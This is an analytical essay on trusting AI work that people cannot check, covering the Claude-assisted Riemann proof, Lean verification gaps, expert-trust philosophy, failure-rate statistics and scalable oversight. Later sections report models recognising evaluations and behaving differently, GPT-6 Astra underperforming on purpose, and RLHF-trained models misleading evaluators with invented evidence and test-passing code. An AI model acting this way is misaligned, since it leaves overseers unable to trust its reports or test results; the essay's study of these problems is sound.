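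Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. It leaves out one other possibility, that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis contains an error every expert missed. Sutherland also tested for this by checking whether the proof yields other statements that are mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis. The remaining doubt is very small, and probably smaller than the doubt about many long proofs that only human referees have read.

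Certification also meant that anyone with a large enough computer could check the result without taking Anthropic's word for it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that the company floated on the Nasdaq in the same week, so outsiders had a good reason to want independent evidence.

### How much people understand of the proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, again with Claude. One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but ITHome reports that they could remove only about 8%, and what was left never compiled. Sernau's approach was to expand all the definitions into one long, flat proof, look for simplifications across the old boundaries between files, and repackage the proof. Some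 parts needed entirely new arguments. Several checkers accepted the result. But Claude had written all the code and documentation, and according to a warning in the project's notes, no mathematician had read it through.

Mathematicians can already outline the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the difficulty to a single estimate, which limits how far a weighted count of the primes up to *x* exceeds its expected size. The excess is at most roughly the square root of *x* throughout certain ranges, which recur however large *x* gets. A zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would contradict this estimate, so there are none. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros on the left.

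Why the estimate holds is much less clear. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing for both, and no person had independently reviewed either in full. At the start of December, nobody had documented a serious error in the proof.

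The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. IBTimes Australia also quotes James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who has won the Fields Medal. The result excited him, but he called its origin in an AI system "slightly unsatisfying" and pointed out that nobody had a complete understanding of the proof so far.

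### Proving the wrong statement

The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually easy theorem to certify because its statement was already in a library that people had checked. In general someone has to translate the claim into Lean, and no kernel can tell whether the translation is what the author meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

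In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well-formed.

People would soon notice this slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author had excluded zero but accidentally added the condition that *a* equals *b*. The equation would become 2*aⁿ* = *cⁿ*, which has no solution because the *n*th root of 2 is not a fraction. An undergraduate could prove that, every checker would accept the proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

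Anyone competent in Lean would notice a mistake in a one-line statement. But Mathlib still lacks many concepts used in modern theorems, so some statements are very long. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

Axiom had also announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it. This makes sense, because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible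 to prove. But it means that people are inferring what the theorem says from the fact that a machine proved it.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that an AI system had written. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them, about 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard expected the remaining tests to succeed. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has withdrawn three papers that had no Lean code.

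In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett writes that he downloaded all the formal proofs in OpenAI's release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, though he understood none of them. It is impressive that an outsider can do this, but such checks could not have revealed the 38 mismatches, because those proofs are valid. To find a mismatch, someone has to read and understand both the paper and the Lean statement.

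### The written proof and the checked proof

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not be the proof that people read. In September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this could happen. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they diverge.

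They introduce the problem with a small example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate an incorrect proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem is that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The incorrect proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because when *x* is 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in which the square can't be negative and the other factor is nonnegative when *x* is at least −1. Lean accepted this proof, but that doesn't show that the argument the model was asked to translate is correct.

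This happens because an AI system searching for a Lean proof keeps revising its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not check whether the reasoning resembles the original argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

In the Navier–Stokes case, Bastounis and colleagues looked closely at two estimates. One of them controls a function that results from undoing a differentiation. If *N* is the differentiation, *F* the original function, and ‖·‖ᵣ the largest size of a function and its derivatives up to order *r*, the two versions are:

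- written paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of *F*. This difference arises because OpenAI's paper sums an infinite series whose terms shrink with the third power of the frequency, while the Lean code sums one whose terms shrink with the fourth. The other estimate concerns the fluid's pressure. The Lean version includes an extra quantity that measures how steeply the difference between two flows varies, and it derives its bound by a substantially different argument.

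Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they deny that it certifies the paper, and they want the paper to go through the same peer review as any other. Someone who only wants to know whether a fluid can blow up can rely on the code, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

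Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. But a result about every possible text does not imply that people can't compare one paper with one Lean file. They did so themselves, working carefully by hand and using GPT-6 Astra to help look for discrepancies.

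Some writers are open about the gap. *Faster-than-power-law decay of order parameter correlations in the two-dimensional RP$^2$ model* (2026) presents a theorem about a physics model that AI proved without any mathematical insight from the person prompting it, a self-described non-mathematician. The writer was not qualified to verify the proof and did not want to release possible "AI slop", but published it because the AI had also produced a complete Lean version. The paper warns that its written proof may not fully match the Lean one. A reader of such a paper is in a similar position to the vaccine official with her well-written explanation, but at least knows that the conclusion is true.

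### Whether correctness is enough

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, questions the value of machine-checked proofs that computer programs are correct. It argues that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, and mistakes tend to surface along the way. According to the paper, this process never begins for a formal verification, which is so long and tedious that nobody wants to read it.

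The Riemann case partly answers them. A social process did begin within hours, but it was mostly about the statement, the compilation and the checkers, because people could examine these. That seems a sound basis for believing the theorem, but it does not give mathematicians the other things they get from reading and reworking a proof.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that even a correct, readable proof contributes to its field only if people digest it. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, whereas current AI tools are quite opaque about how they solved a problem. The most important results then go through what Tao calls canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate a theorem in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect the theorem to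 related results and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and the least suited to optimisation by AI. He adds that AI tools owe their success in mathematics to canonicalization, because they learned from the theories that people had rebuilt over centuries.

Others go further and say the Riemann result is not really a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people insight. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took a similar view before the announcement. According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, he said in an interview that a vast Lean proof that nobody could read would not count, for him, as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

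In the same interviews, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that high confidence in the result would be a great achievement even if nobody understood the proof at first. Ken Ono, a mathematician who works with Axiom, pointed out that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis would establish their conclusions, whether or not anyone could explain it.

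Mathematicians have accepted results on similar grounds before. They proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Tao noted in his own interview that there is still no conceptually clear proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how developments of this kind moved mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where a well-designed experiment counts as evidence alongside theory. Human checking was already reaching its limits before AI wrote proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked the people who formalise mathematics to check one of his proofs because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure of the argument. Half a year later they confirmed that it was correct.

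The two sides are largely arguing about different uses of a proof. People can rely on the Riemann Hypothesis if they know only that it is true, but to judge whether Alpöge's method could solve another problem, they have to know why it worked. Relying on a result without understanding it is also especially safe in mathematics. Understanding is valuable partly because it lets people predict when a result would fail, and a correct theorem always holds when its conditions are met. A procedure for allocating vaccine, by contrast, can work for eleven epidemics and fail in the twelfth.

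### Decisions with no exact statement

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on the blog thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, predicts that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". According to Understanding AI, the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Either way, verification as strong as Lean's is possible only where someone can specify exactly what a correct answer is.

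For the vaccine plan, the natural claim to check is that no other plan would lead to fewer deaths. To make this exact, the ministry would have to decide over what period to count deaths, whether to include people who die because hospitals are full, and whether a child's death should weigh more than a ninety-year-old's. These are questions about values, and officials can reasonably disagree about them. The claim also depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how fast the disease will spread and how many people will turn up to be vaccinated. A computer could prove that a plan is best under a particular model of the epidemic, but the official would then have to judge the model, which may be as hard as judging the plan.

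Medical decisions are also hard to check because a doctor who chooses between two treatments never sees what the other would have done. Even when a trial has shown which treatment does better on average, patients differ in how much discomfort they would accept for a few more months of life. In business or military strategy, a plan that was sound when it was made can fail because the other side found out about it and reacted. Strategists usually can't run the same situation again with a different plan.

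When people replace the real aim with something a machine can test, a system may pass the test without achieving the aim. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) cites Tao's warning that generative AI is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. If the ministry asked for the plan with the fewest *recorded* deaths, a system could score well by sending vaccine to the districts that keep the best records and neglecting those where most deaths go unreported.

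De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had noticed that what people want from a program starts out as an informal wish, so the step from the wish to an exact specification can't be formal. Buzzard's question about whether a Lean statement matches the theorem is a mild version of this problem, because mathematicians mostly agree on what a theorem means. Outside mathematics, getting from the wish to the specification is often most of the work. The vaccine official can verify that the doses add up, that every district gets its legal minimum and that there are enough refrigerated lorries. None of these checks addresses whether the district with the most cases should get so little.

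## Trusting an expert one cannot follow

A strong objection to worrying about any of this is that the vaccine official's position is ordinary. Her ministry has always relied on epidemiologists whose work she couldn't check, and she boards aircraft and takes medicines without understanding them. If it is rational to rely on experts in this way, anyone who worries about relying on AI has to explain what makes it different.

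Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that relying on an expert one cannot follow is rational. He began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to do so for relativity. Hardwig held that if A has good reasons for a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A does, then B is justified in believing the claim without having the evidence. This holds even if B could not do A's research, judge it or understand it. Otherwise, he argued, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

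He also thought that a layman should usually not make up his own mind on a matter that experts have studied. The layman can raise objections, but only the experts can judge them, and he may have to accept that an objection has failed even though it still seems right to him. The main exceptions are reasons to distrust the expert, who may have a stake in the answer, be lying or be covering for colleagues. These doubts matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument itself.

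Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who searched millions of photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs only to the group.

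This answers anyone who thinks that relying on AI is irrational just because the user doesn't understand it. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Somebody on the physics team measured each event. In the vaccine case, the official trusts the contractor's engineers, who trust the system, and none of them has evidence that this allocation is a good one. Even if the system's choice rests on good reasons, nobody can examine them, and no colleague can catch its errors. So the official needs some other ground for trusting it.

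### Choosing between two systems

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig made the layman's trust too blind, and asked how a novice could justifiably believe one of two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. To apply these to AI, suppose the ministry buys a second system, which would send the worst-hit district a large share of the vaccine.

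The official could ask both systems to defend their plans. Much of what they say will be *esoteric*, Goldman's term for claims that a novice cannot check. She can't tell, for example, whether the second system is right that the first has misread the hospital records. But she might notice that one system has an answer to every objection while the other does not, and Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

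AI systems can reply quickly and smoothly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

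The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace of about 50 words per message and a minute and a half per reply. Without that limit, the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 12.

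Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but listeners had little chance of telling which kind they were talking to.

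If the same holds for vaccine plans, a system that answers every objection may only be producing more text than its rival. The experiments don't quite establish this, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, and the survey participants had no duty to check anything. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an official who signs the same day would decide before it fades. The AI also influenced what people did with their money. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised the amount given by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

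### Agreement, credentials and interests

The official might instead ask several more systems and go with the majority. Goldman shows why that can be worthless. Let *H* be the claim that a plan is good, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that a first and a second expert endorse it. Someone who hears both endorsements should multiply the odds she gives to *H* by

[*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

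The first fraction compares how likely the first expert is to endorse a good plan with how likely they are to endorse a bad one. The second makes the same comparison for the second expert, *given that the first has already endorsed the plan*. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first in endorsing a bad plan as a good one, the second fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement is no evidence that the guru is right, however many of them there are.

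Suppose an AI system endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 3. Adding the endorsement of a second, equally accurate system raises the multiplier to 9 if the two systems' errors are independent, but leaves it at 3 if the second is a copy of the first. If the second system also endorses 95% of the good plans that the first endorsed and 80% of the bad ones, the multiplier is only about 3.6.

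AI systems are more likely than human experts to resemble the guru's followers. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. Many products with different names run on the same model. The official would have to know how often the systems make the same mistakes, which she can't learn by counting the systems.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if the followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If a neighbouring country's ministry tested six systems before buying the same one, its purchase is some evidence in favour of that system, even though the two copies will always give the same answers.

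In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, since examiners certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A medical examination covers only a small part of a doctor's work, but it is informative because people who pass it can usually do many things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a page is missing from a patient's file. An AI model may pass the same examination without being able to do those things. Goldman also suggests that people trained by proven experts probably have similar expertise. A model's record gives less assurance about its successor. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was harder to monitor than the model before it. A certificate from an auditor or a public institute would be useful only for the version they examined.

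A novice can more easily discover an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The official doesn't need to understand machine learning to see that the contractor wants the ministry to renew its contract. But knowing their interests helps her choose between two experts only if one is less compromised than the other, and here companies are selling both systems.

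An adviser with a stake in a decision can mislead a client, but a company can influence all of its customers at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. This would give developers influence even if everybody had equal access to the models. Training data can also make a model favor one side without anyone intending it, and asking who profits would not reveal that bias.

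Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A prediction that only an expert could make often becomes something anyone can check. Hardly anyone alive in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that it works again after a repair. A person who is repeatedly right about such things, when there were many possible wrong answers, presumably knows something about the subject.

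This kind of evidence carries over to AI better than the other four, and AI has an advantage here because a system can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon. It works poorly for the vaccine plans, since nobody sees how many people would have died under a different plan. A novice also has to judge which past cases resemble the present one, which can itself take expertise.

### Reliability in place of reasons

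If a good record is enough, the official may not need the system's reasons. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend such a position for computer simulations. They accept that people cannot follow all the steps of most simulations, but deny that this makes it irrational to believe the results. According to their *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The view adapts a theory of knowledge by Goldman, who illustrated the value of reliability with an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one, the next cup is more likely to be good too.

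In the original theory, a belief can be justified by a reliable process even if the person has no idea that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and require researchers to have reasons for considering a simulation reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is supposed to solve. Validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
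2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models with different structures and see which results they share.
3. **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked or failed in earlier simulations lend or cost credibility to new ones.
4. **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself.

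Their example of robustness is close to the official's problem. Researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two very different models. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both gave nearly the same date for the epidemic's peak. The regional model predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would fall ill, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people within a region mix evenly. A ministry could therefore trust the predicted date of the peak more than the predicted number of patients.

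Durán and Formanek think much of their account could extend to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. Some of those methods are weaker for a trained AI system. Verification needs a mathematical model that the program is supposed to solve, and nobody has written one for "a good vaccine plan". Training a second network on the same data is a weak robustness test, because both networks may have learned the same error. Experts chose the assumptions in the flu models, but nobody chose what a network's billions of numbers stand for. The remaining methods, validation and the history of past use, are both forms of track record.

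The theory also has an unsolved problem. The tests that certify a simulation must be reliable too, and so must whatever certifies the tests. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice, people stop at something they can observe directly, such as whether an epidemic peaked in the predicted week.

Medicine provides perhaps the best argument for trusting results over explanations. Doctors can rely on trials when they don't know how a drug works, as they did with aspirin for nearly a century. Plausible explanations have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and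 a form of vitamin A were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, although each had a theory behind it. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because the system can't explain its diagnoses will miss illnesses it could have caught.

One reply is that accuracy on a test set does not guarantee benefit to patients. A doctor has to interpret a system's output and a patient has to accept it. If neither can see the reason for a warning, the doctor may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. A somewhat less accurate system that people understand could therefore lead to better care. Trials that compare patients' health, and not just the systems' accuracy, could show how often this happens.

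Critics and defenders of opaque AI systems both cite a well-known case in which a neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed them. Critics conclude that doctors must be able to read a model to notice such patterns. Defenders answer that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would lie in using it for an untested decision. Both points seem right. The defenders' rule, to use a system only for the exact task on which it has been shown to work, would prevent such deaths, but staff have to recognise when the task has changed, and an accuracy score does not help them do that.

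### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system has a constant probability *p* of failing on each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

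The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 24% | 240,000 |
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

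The official's eleven good plans are therefore compatible with a system that fails almost one time in four, even if all eleven really were good. (For such small numbers, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/*n*.) Even a thousand trials without a failure are compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in a million decisions. A single failure among the thousand would raise the upper bound from 0.3% to nearly 0.5%.

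These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on the alternative and on how much harm a failure would do. It would be excellent for reading X-rays if radiologists miss far more, but terrible for landing aircraft. When one failure would be ruinous, no realistic number of trials is enough, so people need another reason for confidence, such as knowing how the system works or being able to undo the damage.

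### When the record misleads

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose one future case in a hundred is of a new kind, and the system fails on half of these. Those cases alone produce a failure rate of 0.5%, above the supposed upper limit, and a thousand tests that include no such cases would not reveal the problem. An epidemic that mainly affects children could be such a case if every earlier one mainly affected old people.

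Failures can also be correlated. If a thousand tests consist of fifty slight variations on each of twenty problems, and the system solves either all the variations of a problem or none, then the record contains only twenty independent trials. The bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Correlation also matters once the system is in use. A thousand doctors make different mistakes on different days, so others have a chance to notice them. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week, and if they compare results, their agreement will falsely reassure them.

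The calculation also fails if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers gave diesel cars a similar ability, with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. An AI model could come to behave this way without anyone programming it to. Developers reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests, and the model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

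Models have some of the necessary ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that the leading models of the time could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI's adversarial tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that this more recent model can underperform on purpose, but they don't show how often it would do so unprompted.

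Even partial awareness of being tested would weaken a record considerably. If a model recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those, only a hundred of a thousand tests measure its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. The testers usually won't know which hundred. Running more tests of the same kind lowers the bound slowly, or not at all if the model recognises every test. Records from real use partly avoid the problem, but only for failures that somebody would notice.

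The tests also have limits. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates how many hours of a skilled person's work a task can require before a model fails half the time. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. Longer tests are expensive. If each of a thousand tasks takes a specialist two weeks, specialists need about forty years of work in total to produce the answers for comparison. Long records are therefore hardest to collect for the big projects that overseers are least able to check themselves.

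A test may also mark answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers used to compare models. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure raises it, so a score could be wrong in either direction. Many people relied on this benchmark for a long time before anyone discovered how many of its tests were faulty, even though code is one of the easier things to test.

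### Buying what one cannot judge

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence goods* for products and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A car owner whose mechanic replaced the gearbox knows that the car runs, but may never find out whether a cheap adjustment would have been enough. The seller is also the expert who says what the buyer needs, and can profit by doing too much work, doing too little or charging for work they never did. The vaccine plan is a credence good, and so is much of the advice that people now get from AI.

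Buyers manage to trade in such goods all the time. In 2011, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published a large laboratory experiment on what protects them. Sellers learned whether a buyer had a big or a small problem, chose a treatment and set the charge. The buyer learned only whether the problem was solved. In some versions of the market, sellers were *liable*, so they had to provide a sufficient treatment. In others, the treatment was *verifiable*, so sellers could not charge for one they had not provided.

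In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. Verifiability should work because sellers can set prices that earn them the same profit from every treatment, and buyers who see those prices can infer that the seller has no reason to cheat. In the experiment, liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or none. Letting sellers build a reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

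The result suggests caution about some popular remedies, although it comes from people trading for small sums in a laboratory rather than a ministry negotiating with a contractor. A complete log of what an AI system did resembles verifiability in that it proves the contractor delivered the work, but not that the work was what the ministry needed. Competition among vendors might mainly bring the price down. Making the contractor pay for failures would probably do more good.

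Liability worked in the laboratory partly because a failure was easy to recognise. With a vaccine plan, a court would have to decide how many deaths a different plan would have prevented, and the contractor could present expert testimony, or an AI system's analysis, that the number was zero. The ministry could make the contractor liable for failures that are easy to see, such as spoiled doses and late deliveries. The contractor would then have good reason to prevent those failures, but little more reason than before to get the allocation right.

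## Using AI to help people judge AI

The official could ask another AI system to look for mistakes in the plan and show them to her, instead of relying on the contractor's incentives. Methods in which a weaker judge, usually with AI help, evaluates a stronger system's work are called *scalable oversight*. Researchers hope these methods will keep working as the systems improve.

To test a method, researchers have to know whether the judge's verdicts are right, which is hard when the method is meant for work that nobody can check. The usual solution is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. They give the non-experts an AI system that knows more than they do but makes mistakes, and use the experts' answers only to mark the non-experts' answers. If the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts, the method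 might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

In an early trial, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model's. Participants could score well this way without being able to notice the model's mistakes, and their advantage over the model alone would shrink as models came to know everything they knew.

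In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by copying it every time (75%). Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but brought no clear gain overall. The models dated from 2023. Better ones might be more helpful, or their mistakes might be harder to detect.

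### Training on approval

People need help judging AI partly because of how developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, training can favour answers that contain it.

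*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training on human feedback affects people's judgments of a model's answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

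| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading, ratings of this kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on general preferences, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators usually tried.

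Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, so an overseer can face this problem even if the developer means well. But the models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators were in a hurry. They would probably have caught many of the invented quotations if they'd had an afternoon to read the passage, though the vaccine official doesn't have that much time for each district either.

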